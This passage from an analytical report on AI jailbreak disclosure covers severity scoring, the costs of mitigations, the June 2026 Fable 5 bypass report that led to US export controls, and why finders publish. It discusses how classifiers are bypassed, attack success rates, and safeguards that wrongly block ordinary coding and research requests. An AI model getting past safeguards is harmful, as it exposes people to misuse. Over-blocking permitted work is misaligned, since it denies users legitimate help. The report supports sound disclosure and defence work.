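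Rating a bypass higher when more people know about it is a fair way to describe the danger on a given day, because a technique that thousands of people have read is more dangerous than one in a developer's inbox. It is an awkward way to set priorities, because someone who reports a bypass privately gets a lower rating, and probably a slower fix, than someone who posts it on social media. A developer can avoid this by scoring each private report twice, once as it stands and once as if the technique had leaked, and scheduling the fix by the higher score.

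### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* divides the metrics into four groups: Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay constant over time and across users. The Threat group covers qualities that change over time, and the Environmental group covers those specific to one user's systems.

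Unlike CVSS, CJS combines stable and changing factors into one total. Breadth stays fairly stable, but discoverability can change overnight and capability gain falls as other tools improve, so a CJS level means little without the date of the assessment. CVSS also assumes the highest severity for Threat and Environmental metrics that nobody has filled in. Under CJS, however, a technique that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential can get 0 for discoverability, even though the developer can't know who else has found it.

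None of the four CJS axes covers whether attackers are already using the bypass. This omission is strange because the developer of a hosted model can search its logs for the technique, while the maker of software that runs on customers' computers usually can't. A developer that finds real attacks would have to use its discretion to raise the level.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. For years, US agencies and many companies set repair deadlines by the CVSS Base score alone, and the article cites research showing that this was no better than picking flaws to fix at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-driven deadlines for federal agencies with a decision framework called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30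 days. Resilient Cyber concludes that no single score is enough.

Its main criticism of CJS is that the scale ignores where the model is deployed. The same technique is much more serious against a model that can change a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. The criticism is convincing for attacks that hijack someone else's agent. It matters less when the user is the attacker, because that user only wants the model's help and can choose whichever product helps most.

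Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale belongs to the companies whose models are rated, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which covers problems such as poisoned training data as well as bypasses. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and admits to being biased, but the objection is sound regardless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want similar scales for other dangerous subjects. They also point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a reason to rate successful bypasses too low. They propose independent appeals in which a company could overrule the outside expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

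Resilient Cyber also warns that every company and regulator could end up with its own scale. Several scales already exist. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10 based on how many vendors, models and subjects it affects and on the quality of the output. Under CJS, by contrast, a bypass that works on five companies' models scores no higher for breadth than one that works on a single model.

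In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria are very close to those in Anthropic's draft. If the Forum's members all adopt one scale, a finder could compare how two companies rated the same bypass, but the conflict of interest would remain because the Forum's members are among the companies being rated.

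### The available fixes and what they cost

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers changes to the model itself and to the system around it. Retraining a classifier changes the surrounding system, and it is often the quickest response to a specific technique because it doesn't require changing the model. The developer collects examples of the attack, adds harmless requests that resemble it, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The developer can also widen the safety margin, so that a request has to look more clearly harmless to get through.

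Both measures can block legitimate work. Because harmful requests are rare, even a low error rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are part of an attack. A new classifier that catches all 1,000 but wrongly blocks another 0.1% of harmless requests will block about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or ten for each harmful one.

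Safeguards can also interfere with ordinary use. The writer of Resilient Cyber's newsletter asked Fable 5 for recent research on bypasses, set off a classifier and was switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 also refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. It still achieved the highest score on record, but a student or scientist with one of the refused questions would have had to ask another model.

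Developers can block less legitimate work by finding out who their users are. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models block most cyber work, but security professionals who pass the company's checks can apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. This helps an established security firm much more than a hobbyist, who may have no way to prove good intentions. It also gives attackers a reason to steal verified professionals' accounts.

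Training the model to refuse is slower, because the developer has to check that the new version isn't worse at other things. But the refusals work wherever the model runs, including in products that don't use the developer's classifiers. Too much of this training makes the model refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

Banning an account stops someone who is clearly misusing a model without blocking anyone else's requests, but the bypass still works and the person may open another account. If the developer bans someone by mistake, that user loses access to the whole account rather than a single answer.

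Monitoring doesn't block anything, so it causes no false refusals. It helps most with a bypass the developer can't yet fix, because staff can search past conversations for the technique and act against whoever used it, but by then the user already has the output. Customers also have to accept that the company keeps their conversations for a time and may examine them.

A sensible developer combines these measures according to how dangerous the bypass is. For a narrow bypass that produces mildly forbidden text, monitoring may be enough, while a universal bypass for biological weapons justifies a classifier that also blocks many biologists' legitimate requests until something more precise is ready. Evaluators have to consider both blocked attacks and blocked legitimate requests, since a model that refused everything would stop every attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026)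 introduced an index that measures this balance and includes tests of whether a model still refuses when users try common bypass techniques.

### What "fixed" means

No developer can claim to have fixed every bypass. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber explains. The proof doesn't cover how hard a successful prompt is to find, and developers can make finding one harder.

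A developer that says it has fixed a bypass may mean only that the exact prompt in the report no longer works. Such a fix is easy to make but has little value. A better fix makes the technique fail most of the time, even when someone rewords the prompt.

Even if a classifier blocks a technique 99% of the time, roughly what Anthropic's June classifier achieved, an attacker can still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that catches a prompt once will tend to catch it again. But blocking still works much better alongside monitoring and bans, because dozens of failed attempts leave a conspicuous record, and the developer may close the account before one succeeds.

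Outside testers also measure safeguards by how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets through. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Neither model is secure, but Google's would be easier to attack.

Cost is another useful measure. FAR.AI, the AI safety nonprofit that Gleave leads, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Holding in one test doesn't make a model unbreakable, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal bypass for GPT-5.6 Sol in an article published a few days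 later. The gap between the models still matters, because the companies with weaker safeguards could have copied the defences in FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard, all of which other developers already use.

Old bypasses can also survive into new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out, 0DIN tried the techniques it already knew, and 11 of them worked on the first day. Similar tests had found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The true figure for Fable 5 may be higher than 11 because the suspension of access cut the testing short. 0DIN also sells protection against such techniques. Still, the large fall from 91 suggests that Anthropic's safeguards were improving against whole families of bypasses, not just individual prompts. The count doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model's training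 and how much from its classifiers.

A developer that wants finders to believe a fix works should give the bypass's success rate before and after the fix, the number of attempts, whether it tested reworded versions of the bypass, and the model version. It can publish all of this without revealing the technique.

### Reports that led to fixes and reports that did not

The best-documented cooperation is between developers and governments. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described how the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI had helped them find and fix vulnerabilities in their systems. Both companies gave the UK institute in-depth access for the tests, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Testers who know how a safeguard works can look for its weak points directly and tell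 the developer which part failed.

The arrangement was voluntary, and the companies had invited the testers. It is good evidence that developers can act on outside findings when they want them, but weak evidence of how they handle unsolicited reports. The institute's short account also omits how many bypasses the testers found and how long the fixes took.

Established outsiders get a more mixed response. FAR.AI tests models for many leading developers before release and has personal contacts at others. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee they will act on any particular report. Some of this is reasonable, because the developer knows more than the tester about its other safeguards and may be right that a finding is less serious than it looks. However, without a shared scale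 or an independent judge, neither side can show that the other is wrong.

Someone without FAR.AI's contacts may get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did after reporting a universal bypass to xAI. Nine months later, FAR.AI cheaply bypassed the safeguards on Grok 4.5, a later xAI model. It may have used a different technique, so the result doesn't reveal what happened to Barton-Cooper's report, but it shows that xAI's safeguards were still weak.

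Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain why some reports go unanswered. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. On this theory, acknowledging a report creates evidence that the company knew of the danger. As evidence that developers care about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit it and later backed away. They have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason, and reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is understaffed. Ignoring reports would also be a poor legal strategy, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and can show when the company received it.

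## The Fable 5 report of June 2026: a bypass taken to the government

In June 2026, a report of a bypass in Claude Fable 5 led the US government to issue an order that took the model offline for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a narrow bypass, and Amazon told US officials about it before anyone had fixed it or agreed on how serious it was. Most of the evidence about the next 24 hours comes from unnamed officials and people close to the companies, who contradict each other on several points.

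### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the US government about the planned release several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On release day, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute announced that its testers had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Davies as saying that the testers got malicious answers to single questions within hours, and after two more days could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. That sounds more serious than what Amazon found, but Amazon's report was the one that alarmed the Commerce Department.

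Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the bypass with the White House on Thursday 11 June. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), he was on a scheduled call about something else, and officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent directly. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's, were a concern. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

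On Friday morning Bessent and other senior officials met to discuss the model. They consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the model. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m.

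The order was an export control. It required Anthropic to get a licence to let any foreign national use either model. Export rules also cover giving foreign nationals access inside the United States, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone at about 10 p.m.

This seems to have been the intention. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call between Amodei and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei said the order meant that Anthropic couldn't have the model out.

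Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had ended without an agreement by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because the executive order on advanced AI that President Trump had signed on 2 June gave the government no mechanism to stop a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

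### The conflicting accounts

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI official, gave the fullest public statement of the government's side in a post on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. Unnamed officials gave similar accounts to Politico and to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic responded in statements and through people close to the company.

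| Question | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the bypass serious? | Yes, because it gave access to a cyberweapon | No, it found a few minor flaws that were already known |
| Did the government explain the problem? | It raised Amazon's findings and asked for a fix | It gave only verbal evidence, and its letter had no specifics |
| How long did Anthropic have? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate | 90 minutes |
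| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei declined to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Was Amodei hard to reach? | Yes, Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat | No, and there was no retreat |

The two accounts of the timing conflict less than they seem to. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon, more than five hours before the order arrived, so officials and the company could have argued for hours. Anthropic's source says the 90-minute deadline came in a call at 1 p.m., so it would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the order.

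The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass is harder to judge. The company could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in an afternoon, and it announced its fix 18 days after the order. The only way to meet the deadline was to withdraw the model, and nobody disputes that Amodei would not agree to that. The disagreement is over whether Anthropic was willing to work on a fix. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first answered that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. Anthropic's public statement that evening gives this account some support, since it described the findings as minor and the order as a misunderstanding. But Anthropic could have thought the bypass was minor and still been willing to block it, as it later did.

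Mowshowitz considers the government's technical case worthless but thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down anyway while it argued. A few days offline would probably have hurt the company less than 19 days. But Anthropic had no assurance that officials would let the model return quickly, and it feared the precedent. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

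Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible motive for the limits, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access. Anthropic said that the White House never raised this suspicion when the two discussed the bypass. Mowshowitz cites later reporting by The Verge that the suspicion came from a separate incident weeks earlier.

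In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress on the record that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. Other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the type of letter Lutnick sent did not require such a review. The government's case is difficult to assess because the evaluation Kessler cited is not public.

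### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

Coordinated disclosure would have meant telling Anthropic first, and it is not clear whether Amazon did. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted the company. On 18 June, Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and that Jassy spoke with officials afterwards, but they did not say when Amazon gave notice or who at Anthropic received it.

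Mowshowitz quotes a WIRED source who said that Jassy tried to phone Amodei first and called Bessent when Amodei didn't pick up. An unanswered call would not have told Anthropic about the bypass, though Amazon's researchers may have contacted its safety staff separately. Mowshowitz also quotes the Financial Times, whose sources said that Jassy had raised broad concerns about advanced models rather than a problem specific to Anthropic.

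Anthropic's statements don't settle the matter. On 12 June the company said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, which suggests that officials had not told it which report they were relying on. In the timeline it published on 30 June, Anthropic said that the government became aware of Amazon's report, but did not mention any notice from Amazon.

Most likely, somebody at Amazon told somebody at Anthropic before Jassy spoke to officials. But if the researchers found the bypass after the release on 9 June, as Herrera and Nolan say, Anthropic had at most two days' notice. Even Project Zero's deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting is longer, at seven days. Two days is enough to confirm a bypass and perhaps to start work on a classifier, but not to finish one and check what else it blocks.

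A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to a government request for feedback, so it may also not have been making an ordinary disclosure. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, found it unclear whether Amazon had run its tests because the White House asked or entirely on its own initiative. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. If officials did ask for the tests, it was reasonable to send them the results. Amazon could still have sent Anthropic the same document at the same time, with an agreed description of how serious the problem was.

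Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) attributed more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Those finances don't fit well with suspicions that Amazon wanted to damage the company.

Amazon reported the technique privately, but it became public before it was fixed. Anthropic outlined it publicly on the night of the order, an outside expert soon described it in more detail, and by 15 June it was in the business press. The fix came about two weeks later. The disclosure probably did little harm, because Fable 5 was offline and other models would do the same thing without a bypass. But if the technique had been more dangerous, a public argument over its severity could have given attackers the information they needed to use it.

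### How dangerous the bypass was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code that showed how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same:

| Result in Amazon's report | Models that reproduced it in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|
| Identifying the vulnerabilities | Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
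| Demonstrating the one exploit | All eight models named: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model, so an attacker would have gained nothing by bypassing Fable 5 to get this output. The bypass would rate CJS-0 on the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards.

Anthropic had a stake in the results of these tests, but an outside expert reached a similar conclusion before it published them. The company had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US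 Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass". The researchers had used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted new ones, and they needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test scripts.

Moussouris is more persuasive about the danger than about the label. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block this kind of request, at least when the user put it plainly, and Amazon's researchers got past them. Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass, though it considers the behaviour borderline because the researchers got only into the classifiers' safety margin. Officials who heard only that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking abilities could easily have imagined something much worse.

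Mowshowitz sets out a better argument for the government's position before rejecting it. If a bear gets out of its cage and only eats two flowers, the zoo should still worry that it got out. Similarly, a technique that Amazon tried only on easy targets might also have worked on hard ones. Anthropic's comparison can't rule this out by itself, because weak and strong models will both find an easy flaw.

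Mowshowitz proposes an experiment to settle the question. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not find. Without knowing where the flaw was, they would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, then compare the results with attempts using the weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but does not describe such a test. Its claim is still probably right. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

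About 100 security professionals, from companies such as Nvidia, Adobe and Google, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that Anthropic's models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders were losing a tool they needed. Moussouris also signed, and acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence of how defenders use these models, but adds little to what she and Anthropic found about the bypass.

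### The fix and the requests it wrongly blocked

After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

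That is an odd result, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier took very little away from attackers. It may still have been useful, since it would also stop anyone who tried the technique on harder targets, where Fable 5 might do better than Opus.

Users had more harmless coding requests blocked, though Anthropic did not say how many more. it-daily reported one case in which Fable 5 would not look for unused lines in a program without first switching to Opus. People writing low-level software in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be the worst affected, and a word such as "unsafe" in a project's files could be enough to cause a block. "Unsafe" is a standard keyword in Rust, so this would affect a lot of ordinary work.

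Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure shows she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but she was right about the side effects.

The over-blocking later eased. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that an update would give some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Cybersecurity was still not among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic's help pages say that it bills users for some requests blocked before the model produces any output, but only in those categories, which as of September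 were biology, the copying of its models and the development of advanced language models.

### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls came off, Anthropic published a list of commitments. Several of them change what happens to a bypass report after the company receives it:

- It will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and notify the appropriate government officials.
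- It will give the government the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently.
- It will send its reports on threats to the government before publishing them, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order set up.
- A new team will monitor the main channels for bypass reports 24 hours a day.
- For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

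Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Part of the dispute was over how quickly officials could reach the chief executive by phone, which is a poor way to deliver a technical report. With a reporting channel staffed around the clock, Amazon could have contacted, at any hour, people able to test the bypass, and had a record of when it did.

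The promise to notify officials is vaguer. Anthropic does not define "significant" or set a deadline, and the list does not cover what happens to the finder's name. Someone who reports a serious bypass to the company now has reason to assume that the US government will hear of it. Many finders won't mind, and some will be glad that the company can't ignore their reports. A researcher in another country, or one who found the bypass by breaking the terms of service, might want to know more before reporting it.

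### What the order changed for developers, rivals and finders

Before June 2026, a developer whose model was bypassed could normally expect bad publicity and some work on a fix at worst. Now it could lose the product if the bypass is reported to the government. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Kessler told Congress that other companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's nominally voluntary process. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

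A developer in this position has good reason to answer reports quickly and keep a team ready to build classifiers. It also has reason to block far too much, because a user who can't debug a program is a much smaller problem than an official who thinks the model is a weapon. Candour also becomes riskier. Anthropic said at launch that it did not expect to prevent every bypass, and an administration official later criticised it for releasing the model despite knowing a bypass could happen. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

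A developer could challenge such an order in court. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for models people use over the internet. But a lawsuit takes months and may end any chance of a settlement, and the developer earns nothing from the model while it is offline. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and other developers probably would too.

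Companies now have an incentive to report bypasses in a rival's models to the government, because doing so could hurt the rival. The five other companies that called officials are unnamed, and there is no evidence that any of them acted in bad faith. Normally the risk of being reported in return would discourage such reports, since every developer's models have bypasses. That deterrent works only if the government treats all developers alike. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Arab News, 2026) carried a report that other companies were unlikely to face similar restrictions. A company with a weaker model could therefore report a stronger competitor at little risk to itself, even if its own safeguards were worse.

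Finders gained some leverage, but mainly those with access to senior officials. Threatening to go to the government is stronger than threatening to publish, but it only works if an official will listen, and an independent researcher can't call the Treasury secretary. Amazon's experience suggests that a finder loses control of a report once officials have it. By Herrera and Nolan's account, Jassy was worried about every developer's models, yet the government acted against one company. Some Amazon engineers joked that their employer had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

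People who look for bypasses often use the same models for their own defensive work, as Moussouris's colleagues do. If they think a minor finding could lead to a shutdown, they may not report it to a government agency, even one like CAISI with the expertise to judge how serious it is. Someone who does report to the government can reduce the risk of a misunderstanding by sending the developer the same evidence at the same time and testing whether weaker models produce the same output. Anthropic published that comparison 18 days after the order. If Amazon's report had opened with it, the officials might have asked different questions.

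## Why finders publish instead of reporting privately

Amazon could take a bypass it had found to the Treasury secretary. A finder who lacks those contacts and doesn't want to report privately is more likely to post on X or Reddit, where the developer learns of the bypass at the same time as everyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think people publish to get attention, to retaliate against a developer or to force a quick fix, but some finders have other motives. Many hobbyists are playing with a chatbot and want to show people what it did, academics need papers, security firms want customers, and activists object to the safeguards themselves.

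### Interviews with people who test language models

The most detailed evidence on motives dates from the first weeks of ChatGPT. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people about how and why they got language models to misbehave (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). The researchers approached the people who posted most about this online, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included a penetration tester, an artist, several senior scientists and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

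The interviews came to nearly 27 hours of video. After the first one, the researchers asked people to demonstrate an attack, because concrete examples made the conversation more productive. They then labelled more than 2,000 passages by theme, with help from an interviewee who joined them as a co-author for this work.

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed looked for bypasses in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. The study lists curiosity, fun and concern about harm as internal motives, and professional gain and social credit as external ones. All the participants said they had no interest in doing harm, but people with criminal plans would be unlikely to admit them in a recorded interview.

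The study recruited people who had published, which limits its value as evidence about disclosure. Anyone who had emailed a bypass to OpenAI and posted nothing would probably not have been recruited. The researchers also asked why people attacked models, not why they chose one way of disclosing over another. "Responsible disclosure" was one of their 265 labels, but they don't discuss it in their account of motives.

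OpenAI did not open its first bug bounty until April 2023, so these people weren't turning down an established private channel. They posted their results because everyone did. The study is therefore good evidence of what attracts people to this activity, but not of how many would use a decent reporting system today.

### Hobbyists

Some people look for bypasses for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one participant told researchers. Another described a kind of trance in which an idle question turned into an hour or two of trial and error. People in this frame of mind may see the result as a funny screenshot rather than a security finding, and so not think to look for a reporting form.

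Publishing can also be part of the fun. A participant who used to perform improvised comedy said that posting results, seeing how people responded and talking to them were all one form of play. A private report has no audience, which takes away much of the reason for starting.

Publishing can attract a large audience. One participant asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the post. The output was harmless, which suggests that posts earn attention online by being entertaining rather than dangerous. A finder who wants an audience therefore has no special reason to treat serious bypasses differently.

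Attention can also lead to work. When asked about motives, one participant gave what they called a banal answer: "I want somebody to hire me to do this". Employers can see a public post but not a private report to a developer.

The people around these finders mostly encouraged them to share. One participant thought the active group on Twitter was at most a dozen people, who borrowed and adapted each other's ideas. Others swapped results on Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok. Finders were careful to credit whoever had thought of something first. Only one participant described being criticised for publicising bypasses, and that had happened once.

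Posting is also quick. Most participants outside the professional teams spent 15 minutes to an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write an article about it. Someone who finds a bypass in 20 minutes could easily take longer to work out where to report it and fill in the form.

Bypasses don't last long, either. Participants saw developers block approaches from week to week, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. A researcher who waits 90 days to publish a flaw in ordinary software can still demonstrate it on an old copy, but a hosted model may have changed by then. Someone else may have posted the same trick in the meantime.

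Hobbyists could also reasonably believe that posting was a way of reporting. Inie and colleagues found that a few people's accounts and collections of bypasses quickly became a resource for developers. Members of professional red teams said they had built their own tools by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. But attackers can read the same posts, which is a serious problem when a post contains instructions that help someone break into a hospital, though it hardly matters for a rude poem.

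### Finders who give up on private reporting

Some finders consider a private report and decide against it. The simplest reason is that the developer doesn't want one. When a company excludes bypasses from its programme, as Google and Meta do, a finder can fairly conclude that the company doesn't think bypasses are worth keeping secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say "many" people who find bypasses choose to publish on X rather than sign away the right to discuss them, but give no figures.

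Silence has a similar effect on people who do send a report. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after telling xAI about a universal bypass, and a finder who has been ignored like this has less reason to write another report. As a warning, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. They blame such outcomes on vendors that make legal threats or break promises made in good faith.

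That case involved ordinary software, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report only "perhaps early signs" of the same thing among people who look for bypasses in AI systems. Their evidence is the reaction on Hacker News, a technology forum, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. Most commenters were critical. They complained that the confidentiality agreement silenced participants and left them no recourse if OpenAI rejected their report, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to disclose a bypass. One wrote that the work was well within their interests but that signing such an agreement "is a lot to ask".

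Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has made the same objection to bounties in general. She asked why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially when they might not get paid.

These comments show that the agreements deter some capable people. The comments are weaker evidence that the agreements lead people to publish, because none of the commenters said they had a bypass to report. Someone who declines to sign may spend the time on something else.

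### Academics and security firms

Academics need publications, and a confidentiality agreement with no end date can prevent them from publishing a paper. A delay of a few months matters much less, because a paper about a bypass is still worth reading after the developer has fixed it. Academics should therefore be among the easiest finders to persuade to report privately first, if the developer lets them publish eventually.

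*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, which catalogues 35 techniques for attacking language models, came out about ten months after the last interview. By then, many of the techniques participants had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models. Nobody had to negotiate this delay, because the research took that long. But academics can also put a finding online the day they write it up, so developers can't rely on slow research to give them time to fix it.

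Publishing a bypass of a famous model is free advertising for a security firm. In August 2025, one such firm, NeuralTrust, announced that it had bypassed GPT-5 on the day of its release. According to Dataconomy (2025), the firm's head of growth said it was "more than happy" to share the findings with OpenAI. By then the bypass was already in the press, so OpenAI had little or no head start. The article ended with a recommendation that companies protect themselves with red-teaming and an "AI gateway", which are the kinds of thing AI security firms sell.

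Firms can get publicity from a bypass without publishing the technique. 0DIN announced that it had 11 working bypasses for Fable 5, which promoted its scanner without teaching readers how to use them. A firm that also publishes the technique is probably trying to prove its claim, since readers can easily doubt a number given without evidence.

Marketing also encourages firms to tell a simpler story than the evidence supports. A post that takes a leading model offline is a better advertisement for a scanner than a dispute about a few minor software flaws. Hall, writing for 0DIN, called a viral post by the hacker Pliny the Liberator the "proximate cause" of the government order that took Fable 5 offline. Other accounts trace the order to Amazon's private report. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted three days after the order that Anthropic described the bypass behind it as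 potentially "narrow, non-universal".

### Activists

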